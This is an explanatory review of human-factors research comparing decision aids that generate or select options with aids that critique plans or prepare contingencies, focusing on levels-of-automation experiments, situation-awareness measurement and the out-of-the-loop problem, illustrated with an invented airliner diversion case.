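# Decision aids that critique plans or prepare contingencies, compared with automation that generates options

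## Four kinds of decision aid, and what situation awareness means

A decision aid is a computer system that helps a person decide what to do. Pilots, air traffic controllers, doctors and military planners all use them. Some aids propose courses of action, while others pick the best from an existing set. A third kind points out possible faults in a plan that a person has made, and a fourth helps people work out beforehand what they will do if conditions change.

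The point of entry matters because people who work with automation can lose track of the situation they are responsible for. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people perform with machines and how to design machines to suit them) have worked on this problem for decades, and some have drawn a design rule from it. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from the office of the service's Chief Scientist, warns that an aid that recommends courses of action can lead people astray when its advice is poor. It says that systems that critique a person's own decision work much better, and cites one reference for this. Mica Endsley, the Chief Scientist who signed the report, also developed the field's most widely used theory of awareness, so the rule and the theory behind it are not independent.

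### Dividing up a decision

An invented example shows the parts of a decision. An airliner is circling near a storm that has closed its destination. It has 5,200 kg of fuel and burns 2,400 kg an hour, whether it circles or flies on (a simplification). Alternate airport A is 40 minutes away and alternate B is 70. The aircraft must land with 1,200 kg in reserve. The crew has to decide how long to hold, and where to go if the storm does not clear.

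Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, divided work of this kind into four parts: monitoring, generating, selecting and implementing. Monitoring means scanning the displays to see the current state, which for this crew includes checking the fuel gauges, the weather radar and the aircraft's position. Generating means thinking of options, such as leaving for A now or holding and then flying to B. Selecting means choosing one of those options, and implementing means carrying it out.

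Each of these parts can be done by a person, a computer, or both together. Researchers call the way a designer divides them the level of automation. Kaber and Endsley list ten levels, from manual control to full automation. At an intermediate level called "rigid system", the computer generates the options, the person chooses one, and the computer carries it out. Under "supervisory control", the computer does all three, and the person has only a share of the monitoring. Generating and selecting are worth separating because, in Kaber and Endsley's own experiment, people's performance depended on who generated the options and hardly at all on who selected among them.

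*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) notes that some researchers reject such lists as unscientific, as too fixed, and as treating people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley have both replied, partly by arguing that the split of work between people and machines can change from one moment to the next. The objection seems stronger against a ranking of ten levels than against the four parts, which only name work that a person or machine has to do.

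A more important limitation here is that the list of levels has no column for checking a plan after a person has made it. Experiments that compare the ten levels can therefore test machines that generate or select options, but they provide only indirect evidence about critiquing systems, so claims about the merits of critiquing need separate evidence.

### Four aids in one cockpit

An option-generating aid proposes one or more courses of action before the person has formed a plan. When the circling airliner's destination closes, the aid lists options on a screen before the crew has thought about any of them: divert to A now, hold for 20 minutes and then divert to A, or divert to B now.

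An option selector picks one course from candidates that already exist, whoever produced them. If the pilots had typed in the same three courses themselves, for example, the screen would mark one with a line such as "Recommended: divert to A now." One product often both generates options and selects among them. The U.S. Air Force report uses the term "decision aiding" for a system that lists potential options and also rates or ranks them. With such a system, it is hard to tell from the product alone whether the listing or the ranking has affected the user.

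A critiquing system, or critic, takes a person's own plan or conclusion as input and returns possible faults in it. The pilots might prefer B because their airline has staff there, and enter a plan to hold for 45 minutes and then fly to B. The critic would display a warning that this plan reaches B with less than the required reserve. It need not suggest an alternative. If the plan had no relevant fault, the critic should display nothing, and a warning would be a false alarm.

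A contingency planner helps the person work out in advance what to do if a stated condition changes. Here the crew has decided to hold, and to go to A if the storm doesn't move. The planner shows a condition that would upset this plan ("A closes while you are holding") and leaves space for a response and for the fuel quantity at which the crew must act. The pilots fill these in while they still have time to think, so if A does close, they have already worked through their response.

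These kinds of aid can overlap. A critic that attaches a repaired plan to its warning also generates an option, as does a contingency planner that fills in the response by itself. For interpreting the evidence, the important difference is whether a person has given the options some thought before the machine contributes.

### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next, which Endsley numbers as levels 1, 2 and 3. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) illustrates the levels with an air traffic controller, who perceives the identity and position of each aircraft (level 1), understands where each one is going and what the weather means for it (level 2), and projects whether two of their paths will cross (level 3). The controller's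 instructions then change where the aircraft are, and the cycle starts again.

Awareness in this sense covers only what matters to the task, so it differs from job to job. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a presentation to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley listed what pilots need to track, including fuel, the time and distance available on that fuel, and the movement of weather. For the circling crew, knowing the fuel quantity is level 1 awareness, knowing which airports they can still reach on that fuel is level 2, and seeing how the choice will narrow as they keep holding and the storm moves is level 3.

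Green and colleagues stress that good situation awareness makes a good decision more likely but does not guarantee one. A crew can choose badly despite an accurate picture of the situation, or get lucky despite a poor one, so researchers try to measure awareness directly instead of inferring it from results. An aid could also improve awareness without improving decisions, or the reverse, so a trial that measured only one does not show whether the aid improved the other.

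The easy way to measure situation awareness is to have people rate their own. But people may not know what they have missed, and if they rate themselves after a mission, they also rely on memory. Green and colleagues report that scores on one popular rating scale predict how well a mission goes, but only weakly.

The main alternative is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley devised. It needs a simulator. The experimenter stops the simulation, hides the displays and puts questions to the participant about the situation at that moment. Then the simulation resumes. As *Cognitive States Matter*, a study of drivers, describes the method, the pauses can come at randomly selected times, which makes it hard for participants to prepare. A freeze during the holding case might bring these questions:

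- Level 1: How much fuel is on board?
- Level 2: If you left now, which of the two alternates could you reach with your reserve intact?
- Level 3: Where will the edge of the storm be in 15 minutes?

The experimenter scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. Trainers can use the same procedure with ships' officers. In Seaways' *Bridging the gap*, an article from the Nautical Institute, the example of a projection question asks a trainee to predict conflicts or hazards over the next 10 to 15 minutes. For a study in a flight simulator, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, the researchers put 38 questions on paper and spread them over six freezes. Participants turned to the right to write, so that they could not see the flight displays, and their score was the number of correct answers. (These freezes came at fixed points, after each stage of the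 flight, and not at random.)

Good SAGAT questions take work to write because they have to fit the job. *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness* started with 35 candidate questions about sorting emergency patients, dropped five after a pilot run, and dropped three more after three experts rated the rest for relevance. A SAGAT score therefore depends on someone's judgement of what a competent person should have in mind, and scores from studies with different questions are not on a common scale.

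Stopping the task may change how people do it. Endsley (1995), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, ran two studies on the technique's validity and intrusiveness and reported that the interruptions did not disturb normal behaviour. That is reassuring, though Endsley was testing a method she had invented. Hiding the displays is another limitation. A pilot who doesn't remember the fuel figure, but knows exactly where to look for it, gets the question wrong. For slow, well-instrumented work, this may make awareness look worse than it is in practice.

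### Out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is that a person overseeing automation is slow to notice that something is wrong, and then slow to take over because they must work out what is happening before they can act.

The crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows both parts. According to Endsley's presentation, the crew accepted a late change of runway and approach and had to reprogram the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along a route. The pilots wanted a beacon called Rozo and entered R, the letter that marked it on their map. In the computer's database R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked away from Cali. The automation had not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense, since it was following the crew's entry. The pilots took more than a minute to notice the turn. They then spent several minutes trying to understand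 what had happened, and turned back towards their course while the aircraft continued to descend. They knew their altitude, but Endsley found no indication that they knew how close the terrain was, so they had the level 1 fact without the level 2 understanding.

Researchers usually give three causes for the problem. The first is poor feedback. Automation can hide signs that a person at the controls would have felt or seen. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific on which an engine gradually lost power. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot was unaware of the failure. When the compensation ended, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

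The second cause is weak vigilance. People are bad at watching for rare events, and their attention can start to slip after as little as 30 minutes, according to the U.S. Air Force report. Trust makes this worse, because users have little reason to check a system that has always worked. Researchers call the result complacency. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off at Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set, and only one person on board survived. The crew had relied on an automatic system to warn them of this mistake and had not checked the settings by hand, but the warning system failed.

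The third cause is a shift from active to passive processing of information. Kaber and Endsley describe the passive role as observing what another controller does and agreeing or disagreeing with it. Someone in that role may look at the same instruments as someone who is planning and flying, but does less with the information and so understands less. Green and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this account, in which operators understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. Real accidents rarely have only one cause. The pilot of the 747 lacked feedback, but he was also monitoring the automation that was flying the plane.

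Making the automation more reliable does not remove the problem and may worsen it. The National Academies committee quotes Endsley's "automation conundrum", which holds that the more automation a system has, and the more dependable it is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. In a related finding, called the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder, more automation improves results while all is well but makes people more dependent on it when something fails.

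Better displays can improve feedback, and shorter watches can help with vigilance. Passive processing is harder to design away because it depends on which parts of the decision the person still handles, and that depends on which of the four aids is used. The National Academies committee found that sharing the work between person and machine gives better awareness than full automation, but that the gain is generally too small to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

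## What happened in experiments when machines generated or selected the options

The ten levels of automation let an experimenter give one part of a decision to a machine without changing the others, so they are a natural way to compare generating options with selecting among them. The table gives Kaber and Endsley's full list. "Both" means that the person and the machine share that part of the work.

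| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Machine |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Machine |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Machine |
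| 7. Rigid system | Both | Machine | Person | Machine |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Machine | Machine |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 10. Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

With batch processing, the crew of the circling airliner would think of the possible diversions, choose one, and leave the flying to the machine. With decision support, the machine would add diversions to the crew's list, but the crew would still choose. With automated decision making, the crew could put airport B on the list, but the machine would decide whether to go there. Researchers who simulated the cockpit of an MD-11 airliner likened batch processing to the autopilot modes that control speed, heading and altitude, and decision support to programming a flight plan into the aircraft's computer.

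The machine does not always do more of the thinking at a higher level. It generates the options alone at level 7, shares the task with the human at level 8, and generates them alone again at level 9. Comparing "low" levels with "high" ones is therefore a poor way to find out how machine generation affects people. A better way is to compare pairs of levels that differ in only one column, and the list contains several.

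### Thirty students and a screen of moving boxes

Endsley and Kaber tested all ten levels of automation in one experiment. They described it briefly in 1997 and published the main report, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, in 1999.

Thirty university students used a simulation in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of the display. Students received a reward for each box they eliminated in time and a penalty for each one that reached the deadline. Half-finished boxes earned nothing. Nobody could eliminate every box, so the students needed a strategy for choosing among them. Kaber and Endsley wanted the task to resemble piloting, air traffic control, remote operation and advanced manufacturing, where people have to divide their attention among several goals and tasks in little time.

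An option, in this task, was a plan for working through the boxes, and implementing it meant eliminating them.

The students did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed at three random moments, and the student had to run the task by hand for one minute each time. The other two measured awareness with SAGAT, using three freezes at random moments and questions about perception, comprehension and projection.

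The failures were outages rather than bad suggestions, so the experiment has little bearing on how people respond to wrong advice. Thirty students each completed two awareness trials, for a total of 60, or six per level of automation if Endsley and Kaber spread them evenly. An experiment this small can find large effects but will often miss moderate ones.

### Performance and recovery

Students gained the most when they did all the planning and the machine helped carry it out. They dealt with considerably more boxes at the two levels of automation that worked this way, action support and batch processing, than they did by hand. They also did better at these levels than at levels where the machine took part in the planning.

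Students dealt with fewer boxes at the four levels where they generated options jointly with the machine (shared control, decision support, blended decision making and automated decision making) than under action support or batch processing. In their 1999 report, Endsley and Kaber also found that joint generation was significantly worse than generation by the machine alone, and worse than generation by the person alone. So the drop in performance came from sharing the job, not from having the machine generate all the options. In 1997 Kaber and Endsley suspected overload, because students at these levels still had to generate options. Presumably they also had to deal with the machine's ideas.

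In a presentation to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley summarized this result by saying that automation that assists with generating strategies hinders people, and she gave decision support systems as the example. Her summary is accurate if "assists" means sharing the job, but not if it includes machines that generate the options by themselves. The narrower result still applies to a lot of real equipment, because many decision aids resemble level 5 more than level 7. For example, a pilot who reads a list of diversions can usually still think of one that isn't on it.

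Who selected the option made almost no difference to performance. In decision support, blended decision making and automated decision making, the person and the machine generate options together, and only who selects differs. Kaber and Endsley found no significant effect of moving selection from the person to both, or from both to the machine. In rigid system and supervisory control, the machine generates the options, and performance again did not differ significantly between the student choosing and the machine choosing.

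A second measure complicates the finding about joint generation. Kaber and Endsley also counted the boxes that reached the deadline, which stand for tasks the operator overlooked. Students working by hand let the most through. The fewest got through under the rigid system, where the machine alone generated options, and under automated decision making, where student and machine generated them together. Students using automated decision making therefore overlooked few boxes, although they dealt with fewer than they did under batch processing. Kaber and Endsley credited joint planning at the upper-intermediate levels with reducing the number of overlooked tasks. Whether joint generation "hurt performance" thus depends on whether performance means tasks completed or tasks missed, and missed tasks may be the better measure for an air traffic controller.

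After an outage, students were slower to regain control and dealt with fewer boxes by hand if they had been working under batch processing or automated decision making. Those two levels differ in who generates and who selects the options, but both let students queue boxes in advance for the machine to process. Kaber and Endsley thought that queuing drew students' attention to future boxes and away from the current state of the system, including the fact that the automation had stopped. Students recovered better from levels where they had done some of the implementing themselves. Batch processing was among the best levels while the automation worked but among the worst once it failed, and the cause seems to be the queue rather than the source of the options.

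### Comprehension depended on who selected

The students' answers to the awareness questions differed significantly between levels only for comprehension, not for perception or projection. In this task, comprehension meant understanding which boxes had priority and how far along each one was.

Six of the ten levels have the same monitoring (both) and the same implementing (machine), so they differ only in who generates and who selects. Arranged in a grid, with the comprehension results that Kaber and Endsley reported, they look like this:

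| | Person selects | Both select | Machine selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person generates | Batch processing: lower | No such level | No such level |
| Both generate | Decision support: lower | Blended decision making: higher | Automated decision making: higher |
| Machine generates | Rigid system: lower | No such level | Supervisory control: higher |

Students understood the situation less well when they did the selecting alone, whether the options came from them, the machine or both, than when the machine took part in the selecting or did all of it. So when the machine alone generated the options, students understood the situation better if the machine also made the selection than if they had to choose from its list themselves.

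Two more comparisons support this. Action support and shared control differ only in whether the machine helps generate options, and both fell in the lower group. Full automation, where the machine does everything, was in the higher group, while manual control was not. In the 1999 report, Endsley and Kaber also found higher awareness and lower workload when the machine selected the option.

This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if generating options were the part of a decision that keeps people aware. It is also hard to reconcile with the out-of-the-loop account in general, since students who watched full automation understood the task better than students who did it themselves. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to lack of time, because a student who had to select as well as monitor and generate had less time left to look at the boxes. That is plausible for a task with more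 boxes than anyone could handle, where taking any work off a person frees some attention for the display. It fits the rigid system less well, because there the machine did all the generating and students' comprehension was still in the lower group.

It is unclear how far the result applies to slower work. A crew in a holding pattern has minutes to think rather than seconds, and may not use the time a machine saves to study the fuel and the weather.

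No level in Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy has the person generating the options alone and the machine selecting among them, which is how the option selector in the cockpit example works when the pilots type in their own three courses. Comparing that arrangement with the reverse, where the machine lists options and the person chooses, would be the obvious way to find out whether automating generation or selection reduces awareness more. Endsley and Kaber tested only the reverse, as the rigid system. Their finding about automated selection comes entirely from levels where the machine also helped generate the options.

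In the grid, automating selection improved comprehension and automating generation left it unchanged. This fits the claim that automating generation is worse for comprehension than automating selection, but only because automating selection helped. The grid showed no loss of comprehension from automating generation, though with about six trials per level, a real but moderate loss could have gone undetected. The result therefore doesn't show that machine generation is harmless.

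### The experiments before and after

In an earlier experiment, published in 1995, people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from rules. After the system failed, people took longer to decide, and slower decisions were associated with low awareness. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept while working with the system. This is much better evidence for the out-of-the-loop problem than the boxes provide. But the experiment didn't separate generating options from choosing among them, so it can't show which of the two a person needs to keep doing.

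Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, followed up the ten-level experiment and added a second task. In it, 30 people controlled a similar simulation while also watching a gauge. Kaber tested how the level of automation interacts with adaptive automation, in which control passes back and forth between person and machine during the task. The experiment used five of the levels (batch processing, shared control, blended decision making, supervisory control and full automation) and ran the automation for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100 per cent of the time.

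The level of automation explained a significant part of the differences in awareness and in performance on the main task, but had little influence on workload or on the gauge. The share of time under automation significantly affected workload and the gauge, but had little influence on the other two measures. Batch processing gave the best overall performance, as it had with the boxes. Running the automation the whole time was the best schedule on average, but batch processing did not perform best under that schedule.

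Kaber and Endsley (2004) examined the same two factors in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*. According to the National Academies committee, that paper also found that the level of automation mainly affects awareness, while time under automation mainly affects workload and people's readiness to take risks. The dissertation and the paper probably describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

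No two of the five levels differ only in who generates the options or only in who selects one. For example, moving from shared control to blended decision making changes both who selects and who implements, and moving from blended decision making to supervisory control changes both who generates and who selects. An effect of level on awareness in this design could therefore come from either generating or selecting.

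### Eighteen experiments pooled

A 2014 meta-analysis, one of the reviews to which the National Academies committee refers readers for detailed findings on levels of automation, pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The reviewers counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage of the task or also worked at later stages. The four stages were acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it.

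Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the reviewers used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties, and measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when every step up in automation goes with a step up in the result, −1 when every step up goes with a step down, and 0 when there is no consistent direction. The table gives tau for the experiments described above, for an experiment from 2000 with telerobots (remotely operated robots), and for all the experiments together. A positive tau for workload means that more automation went with more work.

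| Experiment | Routine performance | Performance by hand after a failure | Workload as people rated it | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with an expert system, 1995 | Not available | −0.84 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Ten levels, 1999 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Telerobots, 2000 | 0.32 | −0.41 | −0.78 | −0.63 |
| Five levels with a second task, 2004 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.26 |
| Average of all experiments with data | 0.51 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.29 |

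On average, more automation went with better routine performance but worse performance once people had to take over by hand, which is the trade-off behind the lumberjack effect. The result for routine performance rests on 16 experiments and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Only nine experiments measured performance after people took over.

The telerobot experiment fits this pattern on every measure. With more automation, people performed somewhat better and felt their workload was lower, but they were less aware of what was happening and did worse when they had to take over.

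The evidence on awareness is weaker. Of the eleven experiments that measured it, five found a loss with more automation, four found no effect, and two found a gain. The average effect is only just significant (p = 0.049, on a test for an effect in one direction only), and the reviewers advised caution about it. The two experiments that found a gain are the ten-level experiment and its follow-up. The ten-level experiment is also the only one here that cleanly compares generating with selecting, so its unusual result on awareness is a reason not to rely heavily on it for conclusions in either direction.

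The measures of awareness also varied. They included SAGAT scores and certain mistakes that the reviewers took as signs of lost awareness, such as following the machine's incorrect advice. A person can know exactly how much fuel is on board and still follow a bad recommendation, so part of the −0.29 may reflect misplaced trust rather than poor awareness.

The workload figures are also somewhat doubtful. The reviewers scored workload in the ten-level experiment as rising strongly with automation, whereas Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the machine did the selecting. Both could be true if workload rose at some levels and fell at others, but then a single number for "more automation" would not show how workload changed when the machine generated or selected the options.

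The best-known result from the meta-analysis comes from six experiments that compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped to select an action. The trade-off was steeper in these experiments, with an average tau of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance by hand after a failure. The reviewers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine does some or all of the choosing for them. They advised designers who worry about such failures to keep people at least partly involved in deciding and in carrying out the decision. They also doubted that a medium level of automation is always best, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

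The −0.90 measures performance rather than awareness, and it is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured how people performed by hand after a failure. Three of the six measured awareness; one found a loss and two found no effect. The meta-analysis therefore gives little direct evidence that awareness falls when machines generate or select the options.

The reviewers' scheme also cannot separate generating options from selecting one. Its third stage, selecting an action, covers everything from a machine that offers a person several options to one that decides and acts by itself. A machine that lists diversions for the crew and a machine that picks the diversion both belong to this stage. If anything, the scheme treats offering options as the milder form of automation, since it ranks lower within the stage.

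### How later guidance groups the two

The U.S. Air Force report also groups option generation with decision making when it discusses awareness, though it lists them as separate functions. It says people have less trouble staying aware when a machine gathers and presents information or carries out tasks than when it generates options or selects the best course of action, and that the difference is larger when the machine is not perfectly reliable. Consistent with this, people in an experiment on adaptive automation adapted better when the machine switched in and out of gathering information or carrying out actions than when it switched in and out of analysis and decision-making.

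According to the Air Force report, automating decision making raises workload and generally helps only when workload is low, but Endsley and Kaber found in their ten-level experiment that automating the selection lowered workload. The kind of task may explain the difference. People have less to do when the machine's choice takes effect by itself, but checking each recommendation before accepting it adds work.

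The National Academies committee also treats decision making as a single stage between awareness and action. It expects AI to be most useful, and least likely to leave people out of the loop, when it improves their understanding of events. It thinks AI that improves decisions may also help if people can easily see the basis for a recommendation. The committee's advice is the same whether the machine lists the options or ranks them.

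### Students and professionals

Of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, 14 used students, one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and three used experts. The reviewers looked for a difference between experts and novices and found none, but three experiments are too few to establish whether one exists. Trained operators have practised for failures, know which readings go together, and have colleagues in the room. Any of these could protect their awareness in a way that experiments with students watching boxes on a screen would not show.

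Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning have made this objection most forcefully. They studied professional operators in realistic simulations of nuclear control rooms and did not find the trade-off that the meta-analysis describes. If they are right, designers of complex systems have been relying on experiments that don't resemble the work operators do.

The National Academies committee reports that Kaber and Endsley have also defended levels of automation against critics. They argue that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, offer a systematic way to work out how automation affects awareness, workload and performance, and concern choices that every designer has to make anyway. This seems right as a defence of the vocabulary, since somebody has to decide whether the cockpit screen will list diversions, whichever theory of awareness is correct. But only experiments with professionals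 can answer the complaint about evidence. Even then, finding no effect in a control room is not decisive, because such studies usually involve few crews, and skilled people may keep up their performance for a while after their awareness has begun to slip.

### How strong the claim is

The evidence is weak that machines reduce people's awareness more by generating options than by selecting them. One small experiment, in which students did a fast artificial task, comes close to testing this, and the source of the options had no detectable effect on awareness. Option generation had a clear effect only on the number of tasks people dealt with, and only when the person and the machine both generated options.

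There is better evidence for a broader claim that doesn't distinguish between parts of the decision. People who leave the decision to a machine tend to do worse when the machine fails. The evidence on whether they are also less aware of the situation is mixed, but it leans toward their being less aware. These findings give some reason to prefer aids that leave the decision to the person, but no reason to think that having a machine list options is more dangerous than having it rank them.

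A direct test would not be hard to design. It would need three groups of professional pilots. The first would choose from a machine's list of diversions, the second would write its own list and let the machine choose, and the third would do both jobs unaided. All three would fly the same slow scenario and answer the same SAGAT questions.

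## Why generating options may matter more to awareness than choosing among them

The experiments give little support to the idea that generating options matters more to awareness than selecting them, but there are four reasons to expect it. Two come from Kaber and Endsley. Planning is active work, which may keep people engaged with the situation, and a machine's suggestions give a person who is already planning more to deal with. The other two come from laboratory experiments on memory and a study of how fire commanders make decisions. The four reasons lead to different predictions, so a result can support one and count against another.

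### What the crew has to find out

In Kaber and Endsley's account, a passive overseer mostly scans sources of information, while someone in direct control also plans, decides, selects responses and carries them out. Planning and selecting are both active, so the account alone gives no reason to think that generating options matters more than choosing among them. That conclusion also depends on generating options requiring more knowledge of the situation. Someone inventing an option has to search the situation for possibilities and predict how they would unfold, while someone choosing from a list can rely on the information it shows.

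To plan for themselves, the pilots of the circling airliner have to work out how long each alternate stays within reach. Flying to B takes 2,800 kg of fuel and the reserve is another 1,200 kg, so they must leave for B with at least 4,000 kg. They have 5,200 kg and burn 40 kg a minute, so they can hold for 30 minutes before B is out of reach. The same calculation for A gives 60 minutes.

Now suppose a machine lists three plans with the fuel remaining on landing: divert to A now (3,600 kg), hold for 20 minutes and then fly to A (2,800 kg), or divert to B now (2,400 kg). All three leave more than the required reserve. The pilots might choose the first because it leaves the most fuel, or the second because it gives the storm some time to move. They can do either without learning that B will be out of reach after 30 minutes.

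| What the crew might need to know | To invent a plan | To pick from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel on board and rate of burn (level 1) | Yes | No, the list shows fuel on landing |
| Which airports are open and within range (level 2) | Yes | No, the list names A and B |
| How long each alternate stays within reach (level 2) | Yes, 30 minutes for B and 60 for A | No |
| Where the storm is heading (level 3) | Yes, to judge whether holding is worthwhile and whether A will stay open | Only if the crew questions the list |

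The table gives the minimum each task requires, and people often do more. Airline pilots routinely track fuel and weather, whoever thinks of the diversions. People can also invent a plan lazily, for example by going wherever they went last time. And a list of options can add to what a crew knows if it includes an airport they had not considered.

People who choose from a list should therefore know less than people who plan for themselves, but mainly about facts the list leaves out. If the machine added "B is out of reach after 30 minutes" to its display, the gap in knowledge of that fact should shrink or disappear.

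The ten-level experiment with the moving boxes does not support this explanation, since students who generated their own options understood the task no better than students who chose from the machine's. But it is a weak test because all the boxes were on one screen, so a student choosing from the machine's list had the same information in view as a student making a plan. In a cockpit, information about the fuel, the storm and the state of the alternates is in different places, and a crew that doesn't need one piece of it may not look for it. A better test would record what pilots consulted before they decided, then ask them about facts that were on the list and facts that were not.

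### Memory for one's own ideas

People remember what they produce better than what they are given. Slamecka and Graf named this finding in *The Generation Effect* (1978) and demonstrated it in five experiments with students. In a typical experiment, students saw a word, the first letter of a second word, and a rule relating the two. Given "rapid", the letter f and the rule "synonym", they would say "fast". In the comparison condition, students read the complete pair aloud. Both conditions used the same words, so students who produced their own answers could not gain an advantage by thinking of unusually memorable ones.

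Students later recognised more of the words they had produced, and were more confident about them. Expecting a test made no difference. *The generation effect* (2007), a meta-analysis by Bertsch and colleagues, combined 445 results from 86 studies and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations. A 2020 meta-analysis of 126 articles put the benefit at about ten percentage points, or about eight after a rough correction for unpublished studies.

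If this carries over to decision aids, a crew should remember a diversion it invented better than one it read on a screen. But remembering the plan is different from being aware of the situation. The plan corresponds to "fast" in the word experiments, and the fuel and weather that led to it correspond to "rapid".

Slamecka and Graf tested students' memory for both the prompts and the answers. They suspected that producing an answer might make people pay closer attention to everything on the card, which would also improve their memory for the prompt. In their third experiment, which used 66 rhyming pairs, students recognised words they had produced better than words they had read, but producing an answer did not help them recognise its prompt. This is some evidence against the idea that generating an answer increases attention in general, though students did not have to search for the prompt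 because it was printed on the card.

The results of their fifth experiment, in which students recalled words rather than recognised them, were less clear. Students recalled 68 per cent of the answers they had produced and 61 per cent of those they had read. For the prompts, the figures were 53 and 51 per cent. Producing the answers seemed to improve recall of the answers more than recall of the prompts, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Slamecka and Graf suggested waiting for a replication with more people.

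Pilots have to calculate some facts about their situation, such as the 30-minute limit on B. The 2020 meta-analysis found a larger generation effect for numbers than for words, and for calculation than for the usual task of completing a word. Pilots who calculate the limit should therefore remember it better than pilots who read it. This seems like the most plausible way for the generation effect to improve awareness. It would mostly help with comprehension and projection, since pilots can read basic facts such as fuel level directly from a gauge.

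It is hard to say how large the benefit would be in a cockpit. *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* cites a benefit of about 14 percentage points when the same people both produce and read words, but only 7 when separate groups do each. This is possibly because people who do both pay more attention to the words they produce and less to the words they read. A crew that always uses an option-generating aid is more like one of the separate groups, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide.

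According to *Generation and the subjective feeling of “aha!” are independently related to learning*, the generation effect grows with the interval before the test, whereas a crew needs to understand its situation within minutes. The same paper counts solving a problem, rather than being shown the solution, as generation, and solving a problem is closer to planning a diversion than completing a word is.

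Two papers differ on what the 2007 meta-analysis showed about task difficulty. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* cites it as showing larger effects for simple tasks, while the paper on "aha!" cites it as showing that difficulty made no difference. The 2020 meta-analysis found benefits of about 17 percentage points for both easy and hard tasks, which supports the second reading. It also found that people remembered more, at least on tests of recall, when they were freer to choose what to produce. That might favour planning, which is much more open than supplying a word that begins with f.

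A bigger problem is that the words in these experiments stayed the same, whereas facts in dynamic work go out of date. Suppose the pilots calculate that they would reach B with 2,400 kg of fuel. After another 20 minutes of holding, the figure is 1,600 kg. Remembering the first figure does not help them unless they update it, and it might do harm if it makes them less inclined to check. Awareness depends on replacing old facts as well as retaining them, and word-list tests do not measure how well people replace them.

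The generation effect could also distort measurements of awareness, because SAGAT partly tests memory. If pilots who planned for themselves scored higher, they might have understood the situation better or just remembered more of the figures. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by also measuring how quickly each group noticed a change while the displays were in view.

### How experts arrive at an option

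Experienced people often make decisions without thinking of several options and comparing them, contrary to what the argument has assumed so far. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study of fire commanders by Gary Klein and colleagues, found evidence in less than 12 per cent of cases that the commander had compared two or more options side by side. In over 80 per cent, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do in it. Klein and colleagues called their account of this the recognition-primed decision model.

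Experts may still need to check the first option. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* describes how they do this by imagining what would happen if they carried it out, without drawing up a full list of advantages and disadvantages. If the result looks acceptable, they go ahead. If it doesn't, they may modify the action or reassess the situation, and if they can't find a good modification, they move on to the next action they know.

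A captain in the holding pattern might recognise a familiar problem and immediately think of A, the nearer alternate. She imagines the flight there and sees that the storm is drifting towards A and could close it before she arrives. She checks B, finds that she can still reach it for another half an hour, and changes the plan.

A machine's list of options could interrupt this process in two ways. If the list appears too early, the captain may start evaluating options before she has recognised what kind of situation she is in. It could also lead her to compare several options when she would normally have tested one. On this account, a list should disrupt experts more than novices, who recognise fewer patterns, and should do less harm if it arrives after the expert has thought of something. A single suggestion that matches the expert's own first idea should hardly interrupt her.

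Few of the automation experiments used experts, so they can hardly test any of this. Klein and colleagues' findings are good evidence of how fire commanders decide, but they include no comparison with commanders who received a list of options. It is also unclear how often pilots with half an hour to spare would decide as quickly as commanders at a fire.

Recognition-primed decisions are also a problem for the first explanation. If experts usually get a workable option from recognition, they can generate it without a wide search. In the recognition-primed model, understanding also comes before the option. A fire commander first sees what kind of fire it is, and the action follows from that. Generating an option would then be more a sign of awareness than a cause of it.

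The captain gained new knowledge by imagining the flight to A, and she could have imagined it just as well if a machine had suggested A. So whether people think an option through may matter more than who proposed it. People may be less likely to think through a machine's option, especially if the machine is usually right, but that is a claim about trust and effort rather than about generating options.

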